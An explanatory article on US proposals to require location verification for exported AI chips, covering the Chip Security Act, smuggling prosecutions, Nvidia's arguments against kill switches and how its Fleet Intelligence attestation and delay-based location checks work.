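# Nvidia's response to chip tracking proposals, from rejecting kill switches to requiring location software abroad

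## Why US lawmakers want AI chips to show where they are

Nvidia designs most of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that developers use to train and run large AI models. The US government restricts their sale to China, but smugglers still get some of them there. Since 2025, lawmakers of both parties have therefore pressed for location verification, in which someone other than a chip's holder checks that the chip is at the location given in its paperwork. Nvidia publicly opposed kill switches and built-in controls in August 2025. In December 2025 it announced optional monitoring software that can estimate a chip's location, and in November 2026 it said that cloud providers outside the United States would have to run it. The dispute is now about what such software can prove and whether a company's own program can substitute for a law.

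### The chips and the routes

Export controls on AI chips date from 2022, when the Biden administration began to require licenses for certain advanced chips bound for China. According to ABC News, in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, began to review license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, remain off limits.

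Diversion means moving a legally sold chip to a buyer or country that the rules forbid. It usually runs through a front company in a third country. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) uses court records to describe several prosecutions for such schemes. In Florida, prosecutors allege that two men used a fake realty company in Tampa to send Nvidia GPUs to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The prosecutors told the court that 400 A100 chips went to China this way between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two further attempts, one with ten supercomputers containing H100s and the other with 50 H200s.

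Paperwork checks do sometimes work. In March 2026, the government accused three men of faking certificates that named buyers in Thailand. One of their orders, from October 2023, was for 750 servers at $170 million, 600 of which had chips that needed a license for China. One company's compliance controls stopped that order, and a second order for 500 servers also failed.

The largest case concerns the server maker Super Micro. Also in March 2026, federal prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, with directing a $2.5 billion smuggling operation that used a Southeast Asian front company to get Super Micro servers into China. Gerut notes that Liaw has pleaded not guilty. At the price per server in the failed Thai order, $2.5 billion would buy very roughly 11,000 servers, though prices vary widely by model and year.

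These cases don't establish a total, because prosecutors count only what they find, and much of what they allege is still unproven. Enforcement sums are a poor guide too. Gerut puts the penalties and forfeitures that BIS announced over the year to May 2026, for illegal flows of semiconductor technology to China, at nearly $420 million. About $347 million of that came from Applied Materials and Cadence, in cases that involved manufacturing equipment and chip design technology, not GPUs. If the Super Micro charges hold up, they suggest that a single route can carry a very large volume before anyone notices.

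### What BIS can see after export

A chip may change hands several times before anyone switches it on. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them. Others pass through server builders, a few big distributors and a scattered network of small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that neither Nvidia nor a server builder is liable for a later resale unless it knows that the reseller means to divert the goods, although a seller may not deliberately ignore warning signs. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but tracing a chip through a foreign company's records may be impractical without help from that company's government.

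BIS's own records have a similar gap. License applications and export filings show how many chips went to each declared buyer over time, but not which chips are in a given data center today. BIS requires inventory logs and half-yearly reports from data centers with Validated End User status, a form of advance approval, but its general record-keeping rules don't require such logs. For most exported chips, BIS therefore has a record of where they were supposed to go, based on documents that a smuggler can forge.

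Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but it is slow and costly, and the Super Micro indictment describes a way around it. The defendants allegedly filled the racks with non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, complete with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm while the inspectors were there. Even after an inspection, the government may not have known where the chips were.

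More staff would help, and the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS in fiscal 2027, which Gerut reports would double the workforce devoted to export controls. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would close the gap. A diverted GPU may also do much of its useful work before investigators can build a case. David Rybicki, a defense lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most such investigations take years to develop.

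Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought were likely to end up in China. These trackers can reveal a shipment's route and help prosecutors, but authorities must first identify which shipments are suspicious. Each tracker follows only the box or server it was placed in, so this method can't monitor the chips already installed abroad.

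### The case for tracking

Supporters of location verification argue that if nobody can tell where a chip is, dishonest buyers have a good chance of evading the export rules that honest buyers follow. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, urged House members to vote for tracking, saying that China had repeatedly smuggled or diverted advanced US chips to power its companies' AI models. The House's select committee on China had made a related charge against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* traces the bill to the committee's report on DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, worries mainly about military use. In his committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), he argued that exporting such chips requires confidence that they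 will not reach the Chinese military.

There is also a practical argument, which seems stronger. If chips can respond to a trusted server, BIS or an exporter can check many of them remotely and send inspectors only for those that stop responding or respond from the wrong place. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining remote checks and inspections in this way. They rate delay-based checks, which estimate a chip's distance from the time it takes to reply, as highly effective and not invasive, though of little use while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse. They think any single tool can be evaded, but consider a check worthwhile if it makes smuggling more expensive.

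Tracking also appeals to people who want to sell more chips abroad and see location verification as a fairly small burden to accept for a more open export policy. The opening findings of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) include the hope that better detection of smuggling will allow looser controls, with larger and faster shipments to partner countries.

The White House gave the idea some support in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended exploring new and existing location verification features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. According to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*, Representative Bill Huizenga said his Chip Security Act directly supports the plan. The bill does share the plan's goal, but a legal mandate goes much further than the plan, which told agencies to explore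 the features with industry.

### Locating, restricting and disabling

Tracking a chip, which lets an outsider learn about it, is different from controlling it remotely, but people debating the bill often treat the two as the same.

A delay-based check estimates where a chip is by having a server send it a message and time the reply. A GPU found in Shenzhen keeps working, and investigators decide what to do next.

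Restricting a chip means limiting where it can run or what it can do. Geofencing, for example, makes a device work only inside a set area. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill for the new year. That bill would restrict chips another way, by requiring an advanced GPU to have a license to operate, verified before the chip could connect.

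The standard example of disabling a chip is a kill switch, which lets someone other than the owner shut down a GPU remotely.

In practice, restricting a chip is close to disabling it. If a GPU cannot connect without a valid license, whoever issues the licenses could idle it by declining to renew. Locating a chip differs more from either, because timing its reply gives the server no control over its work.

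### The Chip Security Act

The main bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act. Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House on May 15, 2025 as H.R. 3447, with Foster and six other co-sponsors from both parties. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version, S. 1705.

Under the original text, the Commerce Department would have 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. License holders would have to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering. Later versions changed much of this. By August 29, 2025, Huizenga had filed an amendment, apparently for that year's defense bill, that extended the deadline to a year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

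The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) notes that the indictment a week earlier had given the effort new urgency. Huizenga then reworked the bill into an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28.

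| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Reliable verification of whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same verification, so far as it is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
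| Reporting of diversion and tampering | Mandatory | Mandatory | Commerce "may" include it in the final rule |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce later finds appropriate | Commerce "shall" require them | Commerce "may" require them | Commerce "may" require them |

Most of these changes loosen the bill. Under the June text, Commerce would write the recommendations that limit its own duty to act, and it could waive the requirements altogether if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness. One change tightens the reporting duty. The 2025 bill required a report when a license holder had credible information that something was wrong. The committee text required one whenever a mechanism failed to confirm, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, that a chip had not gone astray, so a chip that remained unresponsive would have to be reported. Under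 the June wording, however, Commerce could omit the reporting duty entirely.

The bill is also broader than the phrase "chip tracking" suggests. The June amendment lists several acceptable methods:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-based company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable
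- location checks in which the chip answers a trusted server, through secure software or firmware
- other mechanisms that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that no diversion has occurred

Commerce would choose among these methods and could set different ones for different regions and companies. A US cloud company that runs its own data center abroad might satisfy the law by attestation alone, without its chips having to send any signal. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, which gives a dishonest operator time to move the evidence. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the replica servers in the Super Micro case support the objection.

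No published version requires anyone to disable a chip. The 2025 bill came closest, telling Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and then to mandate whichever of the studied mechanisms it judged appropriate. This could have led to a kill switch, and it was the current text when Nvidia published its objections in August 2025. The June 2026 amendment drops that item from the study. It adds that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism," or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. This wording is a little weaker than a ban, because it prevents anyone from reading the section as an order to require kill switches but leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged.

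Since the summer, the bill's fate has depended on the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year. In mid-July, *Tech* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's package of amendments would include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. The Chinese embassy condemned the move (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026), and much of the US technology industry also opposed the bills. When Reuters published *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) on November 10, the bills were still only candidates for inclusion.

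On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add the three bills and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Faisal expected the full defense package within days. The package's wording will determine whether companies must report missing chips or Commerce may only ask them to. If it becomes law this winter with the one-year deadline intact, the first requirements would be due around the end of 2027.

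## Nvidia's case against kill switches and built-in controls

Nvidia published its main answer to these proposals in August 2025, writing for readers in Beijing as well as Washington. In July, the Trump administration had again allowed the company to sell China the H20, a less powerful chip designed to stay within US export limits, after blocking those sales in April.

On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden ways to bypass the owner's control, in its H20 chip. In its statement, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates, the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips. It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely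 was mature. The regulator did not identify a specific flaw.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The greater danger for Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review. Micron, a US maker of memory chips, failed one in 2023, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products. Nvidia immediately denied the allegation, and a spokesperson told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that let anyone access or control them remotely (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

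On August 5, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a longer reply, a blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes that it appeared in both English and Chinese. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies Reber as a former US government cybersecurity official and interprets the post as an effort to reassure Chinese regulators and the public.

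Reber's central claim is that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." The "do not" part answers Beijing's question about what is in the chips today, and Reber supports it with assurances but no audit or test results. Reber spends most of the post on the "should not" part, which is addressed to Congress.

### The security arguments

Reber's main objection is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. To work against a smuggler, the switch has to respond to a command from someone other than the chip's holder. Anyone who steals the credentials for that command, or finds a flaw in how the chip checks them, gains the same power over every chip built that way. Reber lists some of the places where Nvidia's GPUs run, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, to show how far the damage could spread. The list overstates what is at stake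 in the Chip Security Act. The act's supporters say it concerns only data center GPUs, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, which would exclude most of the devices on Reber's list.

Reber also appeals to defense in depth, the practice of layering safeguards so that one failure does not expose the whole system. A remote shutdown command bypasses those layers, because it is meant to work however the owner has protected the machine. Engineers could reduce this risk by requiring several separate keys, which Reber does not discuss. But they could not require the owner's approval, because a smuggler would never give it.

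Reber next argues that the law requires companies to remove vulnerabilities, not create them, but he doesn't name the law. He cites Spectre and Meltdown, weaknesses in ordinary processors that could let one program read another's data. When researchers revealed them in 2018, governments and companies hurried to contain the damage. The comparison is loose, because nobody designed Spectre on purpose or wrote rules for its use. It does support his worry about hardware, since software can often work around a flaw in a chip, but the flaw remains until someone replaces the chip.

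Some advocates of a kill switch point to phones, which owners can locate or wipe remotely. Reber answers that these features are optional and that the user controls them. He compares a hardwired kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. That comparison is fair for a kill switch, but a location check is more like a dealership being able to find out which country the car is in. Many buyers would dislike that too, but it wouldn't let the dealership stop the car.

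### What went wrong with the Clipper Chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government announced in 1993. It was meant to give telephones and other equipment strong encryption while still allowing wiretaps. Matt Blaze, who found its best-known flaw as a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, describes the design in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

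Two Clipper devices encrypted each conversation with a fresh session key. Before the conversation could begin, each device had to send the other a 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the chip's serial number, a 16-bit checksum and a copy of the session key encrypted with a second key unique to that chip. Two government-designated agencies each held half of that second key. Police who intercepted a call would read the serial number, obtain both halves and use them to recover the session key.

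The scheme depended on users sending a genuine access field, so the receiving chip checked the field before decrypting anything. Blaze tested this check on a card from the National Security Agency, which had designed the system. The chip rejected reused fields and valid fields with a single bit changed. But it didn't have the sender's unique key, so it couldn't check whether the field contained a usable copy of the session key. It could only verify a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. By trying about that many fields, a user could find one that the chip would accept but the police couldn't use, and so keep the government's strong encryption while blocking its access.

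Reber writes that researchers found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. In Blaze's attack, however, the user did the tampering, and nobody gained the ability to listen to other people's calls. Reber's complaint about centralized vulnerabilities is better supported. Blaze considers the growing database of keys a very attractive target for eavesdroppers. He thinks key escrow would probably have failed even without the flaw he found, in part because Clipper required special hardware when software could encrypt calls at almost no cost.

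The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 1994) stressed in its reply to Blaze's findings that private companies could use Clipper "on a strictly voluntary basis". The government relied on export rules to encourage them to adopt it. Companies needed a special license to export strong encryption, but could freely export products with Clipper inside. Only AT&T brought out a full product, and the government had given up by the end of the 1990s.

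The Clipper analogy works well against a kill switch, because shutdown keys for the world's AI chips would be at least as tempting to steal as Clipper's database. It is weaker against a location check, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues in *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill. Clipper was a classified design that required new hardware and exposed the content of private calls, whereas a location check can run as openly documented software and has no access to what the chip is computing. A central record of chip locations would still interest thieves and foreign intelligence services, but much less than the keys to private calls.

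Blaze's result is also a problem for supporters of tracking. He beat a mandatory check because he had the device on his desk and could query it as often as he liked, and a smuggler with a rack of GPUs would have the same access.

### Location checks and the stronger proposal

Reber endorses software for diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reports and patches, provided that the user knows and consents. He opposes secret backdoors and hardware or built-in controls that can disable a GPU remotely. He does not directly address a legally required check that only reports a chip's location. Users could not opt out of such a check, but it would not be secret or able to stop the chip. Tom's Hardware described the post as urging policymakers to drop hardware-level tracking, which goes further than Reber's text. CSIS observed that Nvidia and other chipmakers had neither openly opposed the Chip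 Security Act nor endorsed it.

Critics say Nvidia argued against a stronger proposal than the one before Congress. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) noted that the bill would require location verification but not kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that location software could not slow or stop a chip, and that companies would hold the data and tell the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

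The reply is mostly right, but the Action Fund overstates the bill when it says that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches, because the clause it quotes does not ban them. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, Nvidia was responding to a stronger proposal that a US lawmaker had made a couple of months before the post, which included boot restrictions for AI chips as well as location checks. Reuters had reported in May 2025 on a plan by Representative Bill Foster that would have given the Commerce Department six months to write rules.

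The main bill, the Chip Security Act, was already moving away from built-in hardware. A marked-up draft from July 15, 2025, on the House Rules Committee's website, no longer required chips to be "outfitted with" security mechanisms, only "secured by" them. So a reader could find a good case against kill switches in Reber's post but learn little about what the bill would require.

A better argument for Nvidia is that a mandatory channel to the chip creates a risk even if its first use is harmless, because someone may attack it or the government may find new uses for it. Other critics of the bill have made this argument more fully than Reber did.

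CSIS reports that critics worry a chip that "calls home" gives attackers another way in. The risk depends on what the chip accepts through that connection. If it only signs a short message and sends it back, an intruder who took over the checking server could learn where chips are or make honest customers look like smugglers, but could not shut anything down. A connection that also delivered software updates would be far more dangerous. Nvidia's data center GPUs already support attestation, in which a chip gives signed proof of its identity and of the firmware it runs, and a location check could build on this. Software experts have said that Nvidia could build such a check without weakening its chips' security, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025).

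The concern about new uses seems harder to dismiss. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a policy group that opposed the early bill, pointed to the bill's study of further mechanisms, which could have included checks on a chip's workload, deliberate slowdowns or a kill switch. In March 2026, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, objected that the bill still raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", in *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an article published by DQ India. FDD Action, which supported the bill, also lists in its summary of the March version an assessment of what enhancements, "if any", the government should make later.

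The best evidence for this concern is Foster's planned licensing bill, which would give whoever issued the licenses something close to Reber's parking brake. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he described the plan in a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review and predicted political pressure on companies to do "a very good job" of establishing where each chip is.

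Foster's plan shows that at least one sponsor regards location checks as a first step. Congress would have to pass a separate law for the later steps, so the plan does not make them likely. Congress could also pass a licensing law if the Chip Security Act failed, although a working network of location checks would make such a law easier to enforce. This seems too small a reason to reject location checks outright, but a good reason to want the bill to include a real prohibition on features that disable chips.

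### Did tracking cost Nvidia sales in China?

Reber also warns that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology" and harm the economy. The H20 doesn't clearly test that warning, because the order of events was more complicated than Chinese authorities raising the tracking issue and Nvidia's sales then suffering.

On July 15, 2025, two weeks before the summons, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States would not sell China even its third-best chips and wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Notebookcheck's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, summarizing a Financial Times account, reports that senior Chinese officials found this insulting. Within a week, the internet regulator told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop placing new H20 orders, citing security. China's economic planning agency, which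 had long wanted the country to make its own chips, then asked firms to stop buying Nvidia chips altogether. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, drawing on the same account, says the agencies were stepping up a push for homegrown chips.

A Bloomberg report of August 12, which Advisor Perspectives (2025) republished, describes notices that discouraged H20 purchases but did not ban them. The strongest warnings concerned government and national security work. Some letters asked companies why they bought the H20 instead of a local chip and whether they had found security problems in it. Bloomberg attributed the campaign to a fear that Nvidia's chips could be tracked or shut down remotely and a wish to move buyers to Chinese suppliers. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Bloomberg that Beijing seemed to be using regulatory uncertainty to secure a market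 for Huawei's chips while letting firms buy the H20s they needed.

Later that month, Nvidia told some suppliers to suspend work on the H20, as Liu reported in *Nvidia Orders Halt to H20 Production After China Directive Against Purchases*.

Tracking was therefore a stated reason for the summons and a reported reason for the purchasing guidance, but probably not the main cause of the lost orders. Beijing acted when no US law required tracking and Nvidia was denying that its chips could do it. This helps Nvidia's argument a little, since even a proposal gave Chinese officials something to cite. But it also suggests that defeating the bill would not reopen the market. In May 2026, China stopped granting import permits for the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that Nvidia had made for Chinese customers, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports*.

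Buyers in other countries matter more to the commercial argument, but the evidence about them is limited. CSIS points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet partly because they worried about US control through its software. Flynn predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as "tracking-free", though he calls allies' existing doubts about US technology unfounded. Neither gives sales figures. The argument depends almost entirely on buyers' trust, because the direct cost is small for a company of Nvidia's size. CSIS cites estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers that would check the chips.

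Six companies expect the opposite effect, though this is also a prediction. They wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 that the bill would bring faster export approvals and more sales, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. A cloud company in Malaysia might resent a location check, but would probably prefer it to a long wait for a license. The June 2026 amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) also makes some allowance for foreign law by requiring the Commerce Department to explain how the rules could work in countries with strict data localization or privacy laws.

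### "Potentially infeasible" or "of course we can do this"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 on more practical grounds, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In an earlier letter, technology and semiconductor trade groups had asked for the technology to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before Congress required it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since the same groups oppose the deployment needed to validate it. Commerce could avoid the problem by running a trial on part of the market before extending the rule to every exporter.

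Other industry objections concern particular sites and deadlines. CSIS notes that some data centers have no outside internet connection and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't respond has not necessarily been stolen. It also says that major design changes usually take two to three years, while the original bill allowed six months. Later versions of the bill partly address these objections with an audit option and a longer deadline.

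Foster says that Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in his discussions with the company, its representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this." His account is unconfirmed. He said Nvidia "never put anything in writing", and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment or confirmation. Foster also co-sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in showing that such safeguards are feasible.

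MIT Technology Review said the remark went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", which would make Foster's account less surprising.

Both statements could be true. Nvidia may be able to build a location check for its own data center GPUs even if smaller chipmakers would struggle to, or if nobody yet knows how well such checks would withstand determined smugglers. The association speaks for the whole industry and was judging a legal mandate, whereas Foster was describing what one company thought it could build. If his account is accurate, though, Nvidia can't oppose a mandate on the grounds that it couldn't comply. Foster said he did not ask Nvidia's representatives why they weren't already checking locations voluntarily.

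## How Nvidia's location software works and what it can prove

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported on December 9, four months after Reber's post, that Nvidia had built its own location check. The company had demonstrated it privately but had not yet released it. Customers would be able to install it as an optional software update, and it could indicate which country a chip was working in.

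Unnamed sources said the software would use the GPU's confidential computing features, which protect data while the chip is processing it and let an outsider verify the chip's identity (attestation). An unnamed Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from the time delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, with about the same precision as other internet services. Blackwell chips would get the feature first because they have more security features for attestation than the older Hopper and Ampere generations. Nvidia was still looking at options for the older chips.

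Nvidia described the software differently in its announcement, as an opt-in service for monitoring power use, temperature and errors across a company's GPUs. The post doesn't mention estimating location from delay. The closest reference is to "compute zones", groups of machines in the same physical or cloud location. Nvidia also repeats in the post that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. This claim is consistent with the Reuters account, since a delay check can run as software on a chip with no tracking hardware.

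The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* also noted that the software's official purpose was fleet management, but that it would likely be used for export enforcement. Nvidia had a reason to be quiet about enforcement, since China's internet regulator was already suspicious and President Trump had just agreed to H200 sales in China.

### What the agent collects

Nvidia called the service GPU Health during early access. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that it became generally available as Fleet Intelligence in May 2026. The service is free for companies that own, operate or rent Nvidia's data center GPUs.

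The customer's part of the system is an agent, a small program that runs in the background on each machine. The operator installs the agent and enrolls the machine with a token, a kind of password that links the machine to the operator's account. According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, the agent first checks that the machine has a supported GPU and a recent enough driver. The machine then appears on the operator's dashboard within about five minutes.

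From then on the agent collects telemetry, such as the GPU's temperature, power draw, memory use and error codes, along with data about the machine's processor, disks and network. It sends this to Nvidia's cloud service, which checks it for faults and alerts the operator. Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, a page of the service's documentation, shows that each machine's record also includes its GPUs' serial numbers, its firmware versions and its public internet address.

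The agent is read-only, so it reports on a machine without changing its settings, which eases the worry about chips that "call home". Customers can check this claim because Nvidia (2026) has published the agent's code under an open-source license. They can see from the code what leaves the machine, but they can't check the analysis, which happens on Nvidia's servers.

Operators also decide whether to send any data. Nvidia's *Architecture* guide lists remote export as optional, and an operator can withdraw a machine from the service. Withdrawal leaves some trace, because inventory reports include the dates when a machine joined and left, and the dashboard shows when each agent last checked in. An auditor could ask, for example, why 200 machines stopped reporting in March. But a chip smuggled before it was enrolled would never appear in these records, so the auditor would need sales or export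 data to notice that it was missing.

### How a GPU proves that it is genuine

An inventory report is useful to an export investigator only if it shows that the chips are genuine, that nobody has altered the report, and that the stated location is correct. Nvidia's evidence is strongest on the first point.

Ordinary telemetry proves little on this point, because the operator controls the machine that sends it. Attestation is better evidence because part of it comes from the GPU itself. Nvidia describes the process, which runs daily or whenever the operator asks for it:

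1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements, which are digital summaries of the firmware and configuration it is running.
2. The GPU signs the measurements using credentials stored on the chip, which trace back to Nvidia.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which checks them against reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware.
4. That service returns a pass or fail, and the result appears on the operator's dashboard.

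The detailed results also record whether Nvidia's certificate for the chip is still valid and whether the GPU's answer contained the right nonce, a fresh number chosen for that one check. Without the nonce, someone could present an old answer as a new one.

A pass means a real Nvidia GPU, running firmware that matches Nvidia's records, answered at the time of the check. This would have helped against the replica servers in the Super Micro case, because a non-working replica can carry a serial-number sticker but can't sign anything. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors do a quick check of serial numbers first, then use attestation of a powered-on chip as confirmation.

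The main weakness of Fleet Intelligence is that it attests only Blackwell GPUs and the generation after them, Vera Rubin. It monitors Hopper GPUs but doesn't attest them. Version 1.4 extended the service to two older families, Ampere and Ada Lovelace, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. The chips that prosecutors say were smuggled in the Florida case were A100s, H100s and H200s, all of them Ampere or Hopper. For chips like these, the service can report a serial number and a temperature but can't supply the signed proof. Coverage should improve as data centers replace their older GPUs, although a smuggled H100 will remain useful for years.

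### What Nvidia's signature covers

Fleet Intelligence can also produce signed inventory reports, which Nvidia added in version 1.5 and recommends for audits and regulatory compliance. The operator downloads a table of its machines and a digital signature. Anyone with Nvidia's public key can check the two files with a free tool.

If the check succeeds, the tool prints "Verified OK". According to Nvidia's *Reports* guide, this means Fleet Intelligence produced that exact file and nobody has changed it since. BIS could accept such a file from a cloud company in Malaysia without worrying that the company had edited it.

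Signing a report doesn't correct false entries already in Nvidia's records. This is a particular problem for compute zones, which were labels that operators created and assigned machines to, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. If an operator named a zone "Kuala Lumpur", a signed report would prove that Nvidia's records contained that name, not that the machines were in Malaysia.

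According to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, the agent now supplies the label to the service, and a machine without one appears as "Unassigned". The operator still chooses the label when enrolling the machine, so this change doesn't make the label more reliable as evidence.

The current documentation includes a better, separate location field for each machine, with its country, region, city, latitude and longitude. Nvidia's sample record places a machine in Baltimore and gives coordinates to four decimal places. The documentation doesn't explain how Nvidia obtains the location. It could come from reply times, from a database that matches the machine's internet address to a city, or from something the operator entered, so the coordinates may not be measured even though they look precise.

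An investigator would want to know whether a location came from an address database or from reply times. An address database records where someone believes an internet address is in use, whereas a short reply time sets a physical limit on how far away the responding machine can be. Nvidia's inventory record does not include reply times, a list of the servers involved or a margin of error. The location is also outside the attestation results, so there is no indication that the GPU's signature covers it.

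EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses telemetry and communication delay to assess whether chips are at authorized locations. That matches what the Nvidia official told Reuters a year earlier. But the release notes up to version 1.9 don't list a delay-based location check. The notes for version 1.5 mention latency measurements for monitoring data flow performance. The check may well be running, but an outsider can't tell from a signed report whether the city it shows came from that check.

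This gap matters more now that Nvidia presents the service as a compliance tool. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia said the service lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits when it announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out GPU computing power. Nvidia has published a method for verifying identity that others can examine. It could do the same for location, ideally by including the reply times in the signed report.

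### What a reply time can prove

A delay-based check works because nothing can travel faster than light. In optical fiber, a signal covers about 200 km per millisecond. Since the signal has to travel from the server to the chip and back, each millisecond of reply time allows at most about 100 km of distance:

maximum distance in km ≈ 100 × reply time in milliseconds

Suppose a company says its GPUs are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a trusted server in Singapore, but an investigator suspects they are in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from that server.

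| Reply time | Farthest the chip can be from Singapore | Kuala Lumpur | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| 5 ms | 500 km | Possible | Ruled out |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Possible | Possible |

A reply in 5 milliseconds shows that the chips aren't in Shenzhen, because a signal would need at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back. It doesn't prove that they are in Kuala Lumpur, since they could also be in Singapore or on a nearby Indonesian island.

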